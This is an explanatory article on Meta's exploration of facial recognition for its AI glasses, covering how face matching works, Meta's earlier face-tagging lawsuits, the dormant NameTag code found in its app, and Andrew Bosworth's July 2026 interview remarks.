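# Meta's exploration of facial recognition for its AI glasses, as confirmed by its technology chief in July 2026

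## Meta's AI glasses and how facial recognition works

In July 2026, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company is exploring facial recognition for its AI glasses. In an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, reported by Social Media Today, he described a feature that would name people the wearer has already met, and he presented it partly as an aid for blind people. Meta had not released such a feature by early December 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*.

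Bosworth heads Reality Labs, the Meta division he set up in 2017, which makes the glasses and the Quest virtual reality headsets. He joined Facebook in 2006 as roughly its tenth engineer and, according to Meta's profile *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*, has at various times led engineering for its photo and privacy features.

### The glasses

AI glasses look like ordinary glasses or sunglasses, but the frame holds a camera, microphones and small speakers, and the wearer can talk to an AI assistant through them. Meta develops most of its models with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) lists the joint range as the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, two Oakley Meta models for athletes, and the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which adds a small screen inside the lens. In 2026 Meta also released its first line under its own name alone. Its three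 styles all have tiny cameras, speakers and buttons in the frame, according to Dezeen's *Meta glasses*.

The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which went on sale in September 2025, are a fair example of the hardware. They weigh 52 grams and have a 12-megapixel ultra-wide camera, two open-ear speakers, and 32 gigabytes of storage, enough for about 500 photos and 100 30-second videos, according to Android Central's *If you don't love the Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) glasses*. They connect to an iPhone or Android phone over Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and the battery lasts up to eight hours. Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2 vs Gen 1* lists a price of $379 and five microphones, while EssilorLuxottica lists six microphones in its description of the 2026 range. Meta (2025) markets the glasses as a hands-free camera, AI assistant, real-time translator and audio player. This model has no display, so if it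 ever named a person, the name would have to come through the speakers or appear on the phone.

The frame has a white light on the front to warn people nearby. According to privacy material that Meta published in Hong Kong in November 2026, summarised in am730's *Meta智能眼鏡及Meta AI安全保障機制 防偷拍及保護私隱措施*, the light comes on whenever the camera takes a photo or records, the wearer cannot switch it off, and the camera will not start recording while the light is covered. However, Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) mentions hobbyists who physically disable the light to film covertly.

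To use the assistant, the wearer needs a phone nearby running the Meta AI companion app. If the wearer looks at a plant and asks what it is, the question switches on the camera, an image goes to Meta's servers, and the answer plays through the speakers. Meta says that before the image is sent, software on the device deletes the pixels it recognises as faces and fills each gap with a plain oval or rectangle.

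Whether this step works as Meta describes is disputed. The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond, which is suing Meta over the glasses, ran its own technical test. *Camerabril stuurt ongefilterde foto's naar Meta* (Kulche, 2026), written for the association, reports that faces reached Meta's servers perfectly sharp, with no sign of any covering. It also reports that the light on the frame stays dark when the camera comes on to answer a question. Meta had repeated its account before an Amsterdam court on 26 November 2026. The test comes from one party to the lawsuit, on which the court had not yet ruled in early December, and it covered ordinary questions to the assistant, not the identification of faces. It is still relevant because much of Meta's case for facial recognition on glasses depends on assurances about what stays on the wearer's device, which wearers cannot easily check.

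Facial recognition would divide the work differently. Meta internally calls the unreleased feature NameTag, and the technology magazine WIRED found a version of it in the code of the companion app. According to Biometric Update, the glasses in that version supply the image, which is compared with reference data on the wearer's phone. If Meta kept that design, a software update could probably bring the feature to many glasses that people already own.

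EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, according to its *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). In February 2025, the group had announced sales of 2 million Ray-Ban Meta glasses since their release in late 2023, as Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year* notes. The 2025 sales made up around 80 per cent of the world market, according to CNA's *Dutch groups ask court to halt Meta smart glasses sales*. Growth slowed sharply during 2026. EssilorLuxottica reported that revenue from AI glasses almost doubled year on year in the second quarter, but the increase was 20 per cent in the third, as Smirnova reported in October in *EssilorLuxottica bat les attentes au T3 malgré un ralentissement des lunettes connectées*. The number of people who wear the glasses on a given day is certainly smaller than the number of pairs sold.

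### From an image to a name

Facial recognition is software that identifies people in images by their faces. It usually works in five steps, and much of the argument about Meta's plans is about what happens at individual steps.

The first step is detection, in which a model searches the image for anything that looks like a face and draws a box around each one it finds. Detection alone doesn't identify anyone. Cameras use it to focus, and it is enough for the face removal that Meta describes for questions to its AI.

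Next, the software crops the image to the box and aligns the face. It locates a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the picture until those points sit in standard positions. Without alignment, a tilted head could make two pictures of the same person look less alike than pictures of two different people.

In the third step, a neural network converts the aligned picture into a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them, called a faceprint or, in some sources, a template. No single number stands for the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. A well-trained network can also do this for faces that were not in its training data, so a system can add a new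 person from a single good picture without retraining.

Adding a person in this way is called enrolment, and the system stores the faceprint with a name. The enrolled faceprints form the gallery, and the fourth step is to compare the new faceprint with those in the gallery. The arithmetic is the same wherever the gallery is stored. It can be stored on one person's phone and contain only that person's acquaintances. It can also be stored on a company's servers, where software can search it for many users, and people in this debate use "central face database" to mean this second arrangement.

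A common measure of how alike two faceprints are is cosine similarity. For two faceprints a and b it is

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The upper part is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The lower part multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If we picture each faceprint as an arrow, the result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

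A simplified example uses three numbers per face. Suppose the gallery contains Anna, with the faceprint (2, 1, 2), and the camera sees a face with the faceprint (2, 2, 1). The dot product is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. Both lists have length 3, since 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the square root of 9 is 3. The similarity is therefore 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. A second face has the faceprint (1, −2, 2), which also has length 3. Its dot product with Anna's is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44.

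In the fifth step, the software uses the score to decide whether to name the face. The developers set a threshold, and the system reports a match only when the score is above it. With a threshold of 0.6, the first face gets Anna's name and the second gets no name. If several people in the gallery score above the threshold, the system normally picks the one with the highest score.

The code that WIRED found follows this sequence closely. According to Android Authority's summary, the companion app contained three AI models: one detects faces, another crops them, and a third turns them into data that the app can check against faceprints on the phone. If Meta switched the feature on, the system would apparently alert the wearer to a match. The code is good evidence of what Meta had built by then, though it doesn't establish what Meta will sell.

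People often use the term facial recognition for two different tasks. One is verification, or one-to-one comparison, as when a phone unlocks by checking whether the face in front of it matches its owner's faceprint. The conditions are close to ideal because the owner wants to be recognised, holds the phone at arm's length, looks straight at it, and can type a passcode if the attempt fails.

Naming someone in a room is identification, or one-to-many comparison. The system has to compare each face with everyone in the gallery, which may well not include that person. The people in view usually have not posed for the camera and may turn away, stand against a window or walk past. An ultra-wide lens also leaves few pixels for a face on the far side of a room. These conditions make the faceprints less reliable than those a phone computes from its owner's face.

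In the Hong Kong material that am730 summarises, Meta stated that it neither offers nor is developing a feature to identify strangers through its glasses. If the gallery contains only acquaintances, the software cannot give a stranger's correct name. But it must still make a faceprint of the stranger and compare it with the gallery before it can determine that there is no match. In the usual sequence, a stranger's face therefore goes through the same first four steps as a friend's, even if the system deletes the result a moment later.

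### False matches and missed matches

The system can make two kinds of error when it applies the threshold. In a false match, it mistakes one person's face for another's, for example when it labels a passer-by who resembles Anna with her name. In a missed match, Anna is in view but her score falls below the threshold, perhaps because of poor light or a scarf over part of her face.

 Anything that hides or changes part of a face can lower the score in this way.

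The scores for the same person and for different people overlap, so no threshold removes both kinds of error. In an invented example, five new pictures of Anna score 0.91, 0.89, 0.78, 0.64 and 0.52 against her enrolled faceprint, and pictures of five other people score 0.66, 0.55, 0.44, 0.21 and 0.08.

| Threshold | Missed matches among 5 pictures of Anna | False matches among 5 other people |
|---|---|---|
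| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 |

Raising the threshold removes the false matches but also rejects two correct ones, and lowering it has the opposite effect. A better model or clearer pictures can reduce both kinds of error by pushing the two sets of scores further apart.

The best match threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. A phone maker will accept some missed matches because the owner can try again, whereas a false match lets someone else into the phone. The choice is harder for glasses. After a false match, the wearer may greet a stranger as a friend, or tell that stranger something meant for the friend. After a missed match, the glasses stay silent, and a wearer who cannot see the room cannot tell whether the glasses failed to recognize someone or no one familiar is there.

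The size of the gallery also matters, because every additional faceprint is another chance of a false match. Suppose a comparison between two different people produces a false match once in 10,000 times. A phone that checks only for its owner will then accept about one stranger in 10,000. With 200 acquaintances in the gallery, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200, or about 2 per cent, if we treat the comparisons as independent. With a million people in the gallery, about 100 would falsely match each new face, and the operator would need a much stricter threshold or a person to sort through the candidates. A small gallery on the wearer's phone therefore has a technical advantage as well as any privacy benefit. However, the 2 per cent rate applies to each stranger, and a wearer may pass many strangers in a day.

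## Meta's record on facial recognition up to June 2026

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, once had more than a billion faceprints. They came from photo tags, the labels users add to link a face in a picture to a friend's name.

### Photo tagging and the lawsuits over it

Facebook announced a feature called Tag Suggestions on 15 December 2010, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. The software stored a summary of what a user's tagged photos had in common. When someone uploaded new pictures, it compared the faces in them with these summaries and suggested the names of friends who seemed to match. Tagging a friend in one photo therefore helped Facebook recognise that friend in later ones, whether or not the friend had agreed.

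Facebook presented its photo tag suggestions as a convenience, since many users had complained that tagging was a chore. Some commenters called the feature creepy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook facial recognition software suggests photo tags* (2010). Users who didn't want Facebook to suggest their names had to turn the option off in their privacy settings, and their friends could still tag them by hand. In June 2011, Facebook announced that it had deployed the feature over the previous several months. EPIC argued that the company had collected the data without telling users or obtaining their consent.

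The first of two large cases came from Illinois, which has a law on biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as fingerprints and faceprints. Jay Edelson's law firm sued in 2015 on behalf of Facebook users there, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The users alleged that Facebook had scanned their faces without consent. A federal appeals court held that they had alleged a concrete harm to their privacy, which was enough to sue, and let them continue as a class (Ikuta, 2019).

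Facebook and the users first agreed to settle for $550 million. The trial court rejected that sum in August 2020, partly because it was far below the damages the Illinois law allows, according to *Court approves $650 million biometric privacy class action settlement* (2021), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The judge gave final approval to a $650 million settlement on 26 February 2021. It affected about 1.6 million users, and the judge expected every class member who wanted compensation to receive at least $345, the IAPP reported.

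Texas sued in February 2022 under its own biometric law. The Texas Attorney General alleged that Meta had turned on Tag Suggestions for all Texans without explaining how it worked, and that for more than a decade it had run facial recognition on virtually every face in the photos people uploaded. If so, the software also scanned people who merely appeared in someone else's photo, who were in the same position as a bystander in front of AI glasses. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, the largest settlement any single state had obtained.

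The two sums add up to $2.05 billion, which news reports usually round to $2 billion. Both cases ended in settlements, so no trial established whether Facebook had broken either law. In 2019 the company also paid $5 billion to settle a privacy lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. That case covered its facial recognition software among other things, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

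### The shutdown in 2021

Meta announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close the system and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (2021) that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in by then. He attributed the closure to growing public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not mention the Illinois settlement, which was eight months old.

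He acknowledged that the decision would disadvantage blind users. Facebook's automatic alt text tool, which describes pictures to people who cannot see them, used facial recognition to name people in about 4 per cent of photos. After the shutdown it could still give the number of people in a picture but could no longer name them. Meta was therefore already weighing the interests of blind people against wider privacy concerns in 2021, and it decided then in favour of privacy.

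The notice left room for Meta to keep working on facial recognition. Pesenti described a company-wide move away from "broad identification" and towards narrower uses in which people verify their own identity, such as unlocking a device or regaining access to an account. He also singled out facial recognition that runs on a person's own device and sends no face data to a server. He wrote that Meta would keep exploring this for its "future computing platforms and devices" and would be public about how it intended to use the technology.

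Both sides can cite this text to support their view of NameTag. Naming people in a room is identification, which Meta said it was moving away from. But a version of the feature that works entirely on the wearer's phone would fit the exception Pesenti described.

Meta also kept the ability to build another gallery of face scans. *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (Tsai, 2021) records AI scholar Kate Crawford's remark at the time that Facebook was deleting the scans but keeping DeepFace, its recognition model.

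### Scam adverts and locked accounts

Meta brought facial recognition back to its platforms on 21 October 2024, when it announced two tests. The first targeted adverts that use a celebrity's picture to lure people to scam websites. According to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024), other software first flags an advert as a possible scam that shows a public figure. Facial recognition then compares the face in the advert with that person's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta concludes that the advert is a scam, it blocks the advert.

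The other test was for people who had lost access to their accounts. They could upload a short video of their face, and the software would compare it with the account's profile pictures. This is verification, which Pesenti had called an acceptable use in 2021, along with preventing fraud and impersonation. Both tests were therefore consistent with the shutdown notice.

In the first countries to have the scheme, Meta enrolled public figures, notified them and let them opt out. Public figures in the United Kingdom and the European Union had to opt in when Meta extended the scheme there in March 2025, after talks with regulators. The video check was optional everywhere. By September 2025 the scheme covered nearly 500,000 public figures, and Meta was expanding it to cover accounts that impersonate them.

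Meta reported that in testing, facial recognition more than doubled the number of celebrity scam adverts it detected and removed. User reports of such adverts fell by 22 per cent worldwide in the first half of 2025, but this is weaker evidence of facial recognition's effect because the drop reflects several measures Meta had introduced against these scams.

Meta said that it deletes the facial data from an advert or a video immediately after the comparison, whether or not there is a match. It did not say whether it stores a faceprint for each enrolled public figure or computes a new one from the profile pictures every time. The difference is somewhat relevant to its later assurance about a central face database, although celebrities protected from scams are in a very different position from strangers on a street.

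### The Harvard project

A few weeks before those tests, two Harvard students, Caine Ardayfio and AnhPhu Nguyen, had combined Ray-Ban Meta glasses with other companies' software, including a public face search engine, which looks for other pictures of a face on the internet. Their system, I-XRAY, could give the wearer a stranger's name and often other details, such as a home address and phone number. *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024) reports that a video of the system, which the students posted in September 2024, drew more than 20 million views.

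In one scene, Ardayfio greets a woman at a railway station by name and suggests that they met through a local foundation. She agrees and stands to shake his hand, though they have never met. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported in October 2024 that the students had in some cases tried the system on unsuspecting people and would not release their code. They described the project as a public warning and published advice on how to opt out of such search engines.

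The two students wrote the code in four days but spent about a month deciding whether to publish the video, Henkel and Kremer reported. Ardayfio also suggested a modified version could help people with Alzheimer's disease recognise their relatives. The company behind the search engine said the students had violated its terms, and it blocked their accounts.

The students' video showed that the camera in glasses anyone could buy from Meta was good enough to identify strangers who had not posed for it. The glasses only supplied the pictures. Meta's software did not recognise anyone, and the names came from services that Meta did not control. The video shows successes that the students chose, so viewers can't tell how often the system found nothing or produced the wrong name. Finding a name took just under two minutes, according to Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?*,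 although the students estimated that a company with its own camera feed or database could do it in about ten seconds.

In response, Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold asked 404 Media to point out that the same search would work with pictures from any camera, as 404 Media's *Well, Well, Well* later recounted. This is correct about the matching but less convincing about how the picture is taken, because most people notice a stranger holding up a phone in front of them, and glasses are easier to miss. Meta also pointed to the white light on the frame.

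Context asked Meta whether it had itself tested any form of identity recognition with its glasses, but the spokesperson did not comment. The Oman Observer reported that Meta considered facial recognition for the first version of its Ray-Ban glasses in 2021, the year of the Facebook shutdown, but pulled back over technical challenges and ethical concerns. In 2025 the news site The Information reported that Meta was working on it again.

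### The February 2026 report and the memo

On 13 February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta wanted to add facial recognition to its glasses as soon as that year, according to four people involved in the plans. The feature would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. Three of the four said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the feature to set the glasses apart from competitors and make the assistant more useful.

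Meta had not decided whom the glasses should recognise, according to two of the sources quoted in the Oman Observer. One option was people the wearer is connected to on a Meta platform. Another was people the wearer may not know but who have a public account on a service such as Instagram. Neither would have let the wearer look up everyone they passed, but the second would have required matching faces against a very large number of accounts.

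The newspaper had also seen an internal document from May 2025, written in Bosworth's division, Reality Labs. It acknowledged that the feature carried "safety and privacy risks". It described a plan to offer NameTag first to people at a conference for the blind and then to the general public, but Meta did not do this in 2025. In the passage that drew most attention, the document stated that Meta would launch "during a dynamic political environment" in which the civil society groups likely to attack the company would be busy with other concerns.

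The memo is good evidence that people at Reality Labs had discussed a launch and expected opposition to it. It is weaker evidence of Meta's intentions in 2026, because it was nine months old when the newspaper published it and the first step it describes had not happened. The newspaper noted that the plans could change.

The same report describes a second project, internally called "super sensing", in which the glasses' cameras and sensors would run continuously to keep a record of the wearer's day. Facial recognition would be a key part of it, for example to remind the wearer of a task when a colleague comes into view. One source said that Zuckerberg had questioned whether the light on the frame should stay on in this mode or be replaced by some other signal. If the replacement were less noticeable, Meta's answer about the Harvard project would be somewhat less convincing.

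Meta had meanwhile loosened the privacy reviews that its 2019 settlement with the FTC required for every new or modified product. In January 2025 it limited how long these reviews could take and gave its privacy teams less influence over releases, according to an internal post that the newspaper saw. Andie Millan, a director of risk review in Reality Labs, told employees at a meeting that the changes would "push the bounds" of the settlement and that Zuckerberg wanted "to push on it a little bit", according to a recording that the newspaper had.

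### The rights groups' letters

EPIC (2026) wrote to the FTC and to enforcement agencies in nine states on the day of the report and asked them to investigate and prevent the plan. It argued that wearers could identify people at protests, clinics, support groups and places of worship, where knowing who is present is enough to reveal something sensitive about them. Democratic senators asked Meta how it would obtain consent, handle the biometric data, test for bias and prevent misuse, according to Biometric Update.

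Two joint letters followed in the spring, and news reports sometimes treat them as one. The Consumer Federation of America organised the first, which 64 groups sent on 31 March to Meta, EssilorLuxottica, the White House and several regulators, as EPIC (2026) reported. The second, better-known letter is dated 13 April and addressed to Zuckerberg. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Massachusetts and New York branches led it, and 75 organisations signed, including groups that work for domestic violence survivors, workers' rights and consumer privacy.

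The coalition behind the April letter, which the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published, called on Meta to "immediately halt and publicly disavow" its plans for facial recognition on Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. In the ACLU's press release, the coalition called the technology "a red line society must not cross". It wanted Meta to abandon the feature rather than promise better safeguards. Meta replied in April that it was still thinking the matter through.

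According to the memo, such groups would be too busy to respond. Judging by the number of signatures, that prediction was wrong, though it was about an actual launch and the groups were reacting to a leak.

### Dormant code and a licence

On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that parts of NameTag were already in the Meta AI companion app. Meta had added them in several updates starting as early as January, before the New York Times report and the April letter. The parts were inactive, and wearers could not use them.

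People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, according to SAN, a US news outlet. That is far more than the number of AI glasses sold, so most of those downloads were probably on phones that had never been connected to a pair.

A security researcher who uses the name Buchodi reviewed the findings and told WIRED that the feature needed few additional pieces to work. WIRED had sent Meta ten questions before publication. Meta declined to answer them, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. It also did not respond when WIRED asked whether it was building NameTag for blind people or those with low vision, the purpose Bosworth gave for the feature a month later.

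Meta removed nearly all of the code on Friday 5 June, one day after the report. A few fragments remained, including a label in an internal menu and an inactive link to a recognised person's profile. Meta did not explain the removal or say whether it had already planned it. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Meta was reacting to the report. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told WIRED that the removal did not undo the original decision to put the code on people's phones, and called on state lawmakers to pass stronger privacy laws.

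WIRED reported in a second article in mid-June that Meta had licensed facial recognition software from Rank One Computing (ROC) for its internal work on smart glasses. ROC earns roughly 80 per cent of its revenue from government clients, according to The Next Web's *Meta face recognition for its glasses came from a Pentagon contractor*. Social Media Today noted that ROC's board includes a former deputy director of the CIA and a former head of science at the FBI.

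Accounts differ on how much of NameTag came from ROC. The Next Web describes Meta's system as built on the licensed software. Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate*, published in August, describes remnants of ROC's software in the app alongside Meta's own facial recognition work. Neither account shows that ROC or any government agency received data from Meta's glasses.

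### What Meta said, and when

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, and Ryan Daniels, a spokesperson, gave most of the company's answers. Bosworth joined them in June. *Meta walks back facial recognition in Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Stone also posted on X attacking WIRED's first report.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Meta | "still thinking through options"; a thoughtful approach "if and before we roll anything out" | Oman Observer |
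| April | Meta | still "thinking through" the decision; would first take "a very thoughtful approach" | SAN |
| Early June, before WIRED published | Stone | Meta cannot answer questions about how the system would work because "the feature does not exist" | The Next Web |
| 4 June | Daniels | "exploring these types of features"; "no final decision"; "we are not building a central face database" | SAN |
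| 4 June | Stone | WIRED's report is "shoddy" and "intellectually dishonest" | Hutchinson |
| Early June | Bosworth | the reporting is "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest" | The Next Web |
| 8 June | Stone | the feature is "purely exploratory"; no final decision | The Next Web |
| Mid-June | Stone | "exploring these types of features"; "no final decision"; nothing has shipped to consumers | Social Media Today |

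Meta's central message hardly changed in these four months. It said it was considering such a feature and had not decided whether to release it. The code is consistent with this, since companies often build prototypes of products that they never sell. But "thinking through options" understated the work in February and April, because parts of the system had been in a public app since January. The claim that nothing had shipped to consumers is true of a usable feature but less clearly true of the code, which Meta had sent to millions of phones.

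Stone's remark that the feature "does not exist" is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. It is defensible if a feature is something customers can switch on. However, Stone gave it as the reason for not explaining how the system would work, and by then the app contained enough of the system for outsiders to describe much of how it worked. Daniels instead called the code "evidence of that exploration".

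The charge of dishonesty was mostly about emphasis. In a 4 June post that SAN reproduces, Stone complained that WIRED waited until its fourth paragraph to say that the feature was not enabled, and until its sixteenth to say that Meta regarded it as exploratory. These are fair points about placement, but they also confirm that WIRED included the information. In these complaints and the phrases quoted from Bosworth, neither man disputed that the code was in the app.

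Daniels's sentence about a central face database was Meta's most specific assurance. It is compatible with what WIRED found, because the version it found kept its gallery on the wearer's phone. But the sentence does not rule out a separate gallery on every wearer's phone, or any of the data later reaching Meta. WIRED had asked whether data about unrecognised people would ever go to Meta's servers, and Meta declined to answer that question, among others. The mid-June statement repeats much of Daniels's wording, but the text that Social Media Today quotes does not include the sentence about the database.

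## What Bosworth said in July 2026

Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed Bosworth for his podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI, in an episode dated 8 July 2026. The episode came a month after WIRED found NameTag's dormant code and just after Meta presented its first glasses without the Ray-Ban or Oakley name. Social Media Today quotes Bosworth's comments on facial recognition at length.

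Bosworth gave another podcast interview that week, to the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz. According to the transcript, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), he argued that any company can rent a good AI model and that Meta's advantage would lie in its products. He said Meta had "a better chance of understanding you" and that AI could do more if it could observe its user's surroundings. The questions listed with the transcript do not mention facial recognition, but glasses that could name the wearer's acquaintances would fit this strategy well.

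### The people he said it would help

Bosworth's main example in the Thompson interview was blind people. He said the "number one request" Meta gets from them is to know "who's in the room with me?" He added that they mean people they already know and are "not asking for a global central database of faces".

In the passages that Social Media Today quotes, Bosworth does not say how many blind people have asked for this or how Meta ranked their requests. Because the claim is about feedback Meta receives, outsiders can test it only indirectly, for example against surveys and statements by organisations of blind people.

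The software has to check every face the camera can see, including strangers' faces, to tell a blind wearer who is in a room. It has to check only one face to help a wearer who has forgotten the name of the person opposite.

His second example came from a veterans' group that works with people who have had traumatic brain injuries. He said they often struggle with memory, and that recognising people is also "a top ask for them". Social Media Today reports that he mentioned older people too.

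As Bosworth described it, the veterans want to know more than a person's name. They also want to know "how do I know them and what's my history with this person?" Storing only faceprints and names would not provide that history. The system would also need notes on earlier meetings, which the wearer could dictate or the glasses could collect. The "super sensing" project that The New York Times described in February would produce such a record, but Bosworth did not mention it in the quoted passages.

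The third use has nothing to do with disability. "You'd use it," Bosworth told Thompson. "I'd use it." He described going to parties where he has certainly met someone before and is trying to remember when they last talked and what about. Meta calls this "the cocktail party problem". (Hearing researchers use the same phrase for something else, the difficulty of following one voice in a noisy room.)

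Some of these uses help the wearer much more than others. A blind person may have no other discreet way to find out who has come in, while an executive at a party without the feature risks a moment of embarrassment. The bystander loses the same amount of privacy in both cases. Someone could therefore reasonably accept the feature for blind wearers and reject it for everyone else, and evidence that blind people want it doesn't settle whether Meta should sell it to the general public.

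### The limits he described

Thompson checked with Bosworth that the feature was not meant to identify unknown people. Bosworth then gave more detail than Meta's June statements had about whom it would recognise. The person would be "encrypted locally to your device" and somebody the wearer had "met in person with your glasses on". They would either have "introduced themselves", or the wearer would have said something like "okay, this is David, remember this person".

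This group differs from the two that Meta was weighing in February, which were the wearer's contacts on Meta's platforms and people with public accounts. Bosworth's version would exclude an Instagram user whom the wearer has never met, but include a neighbour who has never had a Meta account or agreed to any of the company's terms.

A wearer who adds David by spoken command does so deliberately, and David would probably hear the command if he were standing there. Adding him through an introduction is less clearly deliberate. If David just says his name, the glasses have to pick it out of the conversation and attach it to the right face, and Bosworth did not say whether the wearer would have to approve the new entry. Without that approval, the gallery could fill up with everyone who introduces themselves to the wearer.

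"Encrypted locally" means that the data would stay on the wearer's own device and that anyone who stole the device would have trouble reading it. Bosworth did not say whether he meant the phone or the glasses, though the code WIRED found kept its gallery on the phone. The phrase covers only how the device would store a faceprint, not what else the software might do with it.

He had given a similar assurance about the glasses as a whole in a December 2023 interview with Semafor, saying that Meta had designed its devices "so that the content isn't coming to us" and that "it's on your phone". By 2026, asking the glasses about something in view sent an image to Meta's servers. His 2023 answer may well have been accurate at the time, but a company can change where data goes when it adds a feature.

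Social Media Today also reports that the feature would work only while the user is wearing the glasses. If Meta enforced this, a wearer presumably could not run the software on photos from the internet or an old album. This restriction would do little to protect a bystander in the same room, since the user would normally be wearing the glasses then.

Bosworth's remark about a "global central database of faces" was about what blind people ask for, but Social Media Today paraphrases him as also saying that Meta does not intend to build one. Meta's wording has varied. In June, spokesperson Ryan Daniels said the company was not building a "central face database". In September, Meta told WIRED that it was not building a "universal face database", according to PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026).

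The words are close in meaning but not identical. A central database need not be universal, that is, cover more or less everyone. For example, Meta could store the faces of every wearer's acquaintances on its servers and let its software search them. Meta may have intended no difference, but the June wording is the stronger promise, so it is the better one to hold the company to.

### What he left open

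Social Media Today's account mentions neither a release date nor a decision to release the feature. Executives rarely announce launch dates in podcasts, and Bosworth also declined to give Kantrowitz a date for Meta's full augmented reality glasses, which would overlay digital images on the wearer's view.

More importantly, Bosworth does not say in the quoted passages whether David has to agree before the glasses remember him, or how David could later find out that he is in someone's gallery or get himself removed from it. An introduction is poor evidence of agreement, because people give their names to be polite and have no reason to think they are also handing over a faceprint.

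He also did not say in the Thompson interview what would happen to faceprints that match nobody in the gallery. The software could delete them at once, keep them for a while in case the wearer wants to add the person, or send them elsewhere. Meta had declined to answer WIRED's question about this in June.

Bosworth did not say whether Meta would restrict the feature to disabled people, but his party example strongly suggests that it would not. The internal document from May 2025 also put blind people first and the general public second. To his credit, Bosworth named the general use himself, so listeners did not have to infer it from a leak. The safeguards could differ considerably between the two groups, but he did not discuss restrictions such as requiring proof of need or offering the feature only through organisations that work with blind people.

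### Whether this was a confirmation

In reporting what Bosworth confirmed, Social Media Today varies in how committed it makes Meta sound. The article first says Meta is "considering rolling out" facial identification and "exploring" its use, then that Meta is "looking to add" it, and finally that facial recognition is "likely coming" to the glasses in some form. Bosworth's quoted words support the first two descriptions, and the last is the outlet's own forecast.

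Meta had acknowledged the exploration a month earlier, in its response to WIRED's report. The interview added details about what sort of feature Meta had in mind, whom the glasses would recognise, and what arguments the company would use to defend it.

The June statements were short and came mostly from Daniels and Andy Stone, who handle Meta's relations with the press. Bosworth is responsible for the glasses and spoke at length in favour of the idea, so his description is better evidence of how Meta thinks about the feature. He was still describing a plan, and Meta could change any part of it before a release. In the quoted passages, he did not discuss the code in the companion app or the licence from ROC, so the interview does not establish that the system he described is the one WIRED found.

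Meta's position in September supports the narrow reading of "confirms". According to PetaPixel, the company again said it had shipped nothing to consumers and had made no final decision on "what to do here, if anything". Meta was responding to a lawsuit, so it had good reason to be cautious. Even so, the July interview clearly did not mark a decision to launch.

### Did he contradict the June denials?

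Social Media Today accused Meta of an "aggressive and blatantly untrue denial". It argued that Meta had attacked WIRED in June for reporting on facial recognition, and that Bosworth had now confirmed "exactly what Wired reported". It turned Meta's complaint back on the company, writing that it seemed dishonest to push back on such reports while developing the technology they describe.

The best reply is that Meta's denial in June was about products that people can buy and use. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app*, Stone complained that WIRED had not stressed enough that the feature was disabled and unavailable to consumers. *Meta vs. privacy*, a post by the security software company Kaspersky, quotes a similar statement from before WIRED's report, in which Meta said that its competitors offer "this type of face-recognition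 product; we do not". Bosworth said nothing in July to suggest that such a product existed, so on this reading there is no contradiction.

The reply holds for most of what Meta said. Social Media Today overstates Meta's position when it writes that the company had strongly denied working on facial recognition, since Daniels called it an exploration on the day WIRED published. But Stone refused to explain how the system would work on the ground that "the feature does not exist", and the reply does not justify that refusal. A month later, Bosworth explained a good deal about how it would work, although it still had not been released in any form.

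Bosworth's own June remarks are harder to judge. He had called WIRED's reporting "absolutely dishonest", yet his July description shares important features with it, such as a gallery on the wearer's own device. He may have objected to the impression that Meta was about to let people identify strangers. If so, WIRED's readers needed to know that the feature was limited to people the wearer has met. Meta could have told WIRED this before publication, but it did not answer WIRED's questions.

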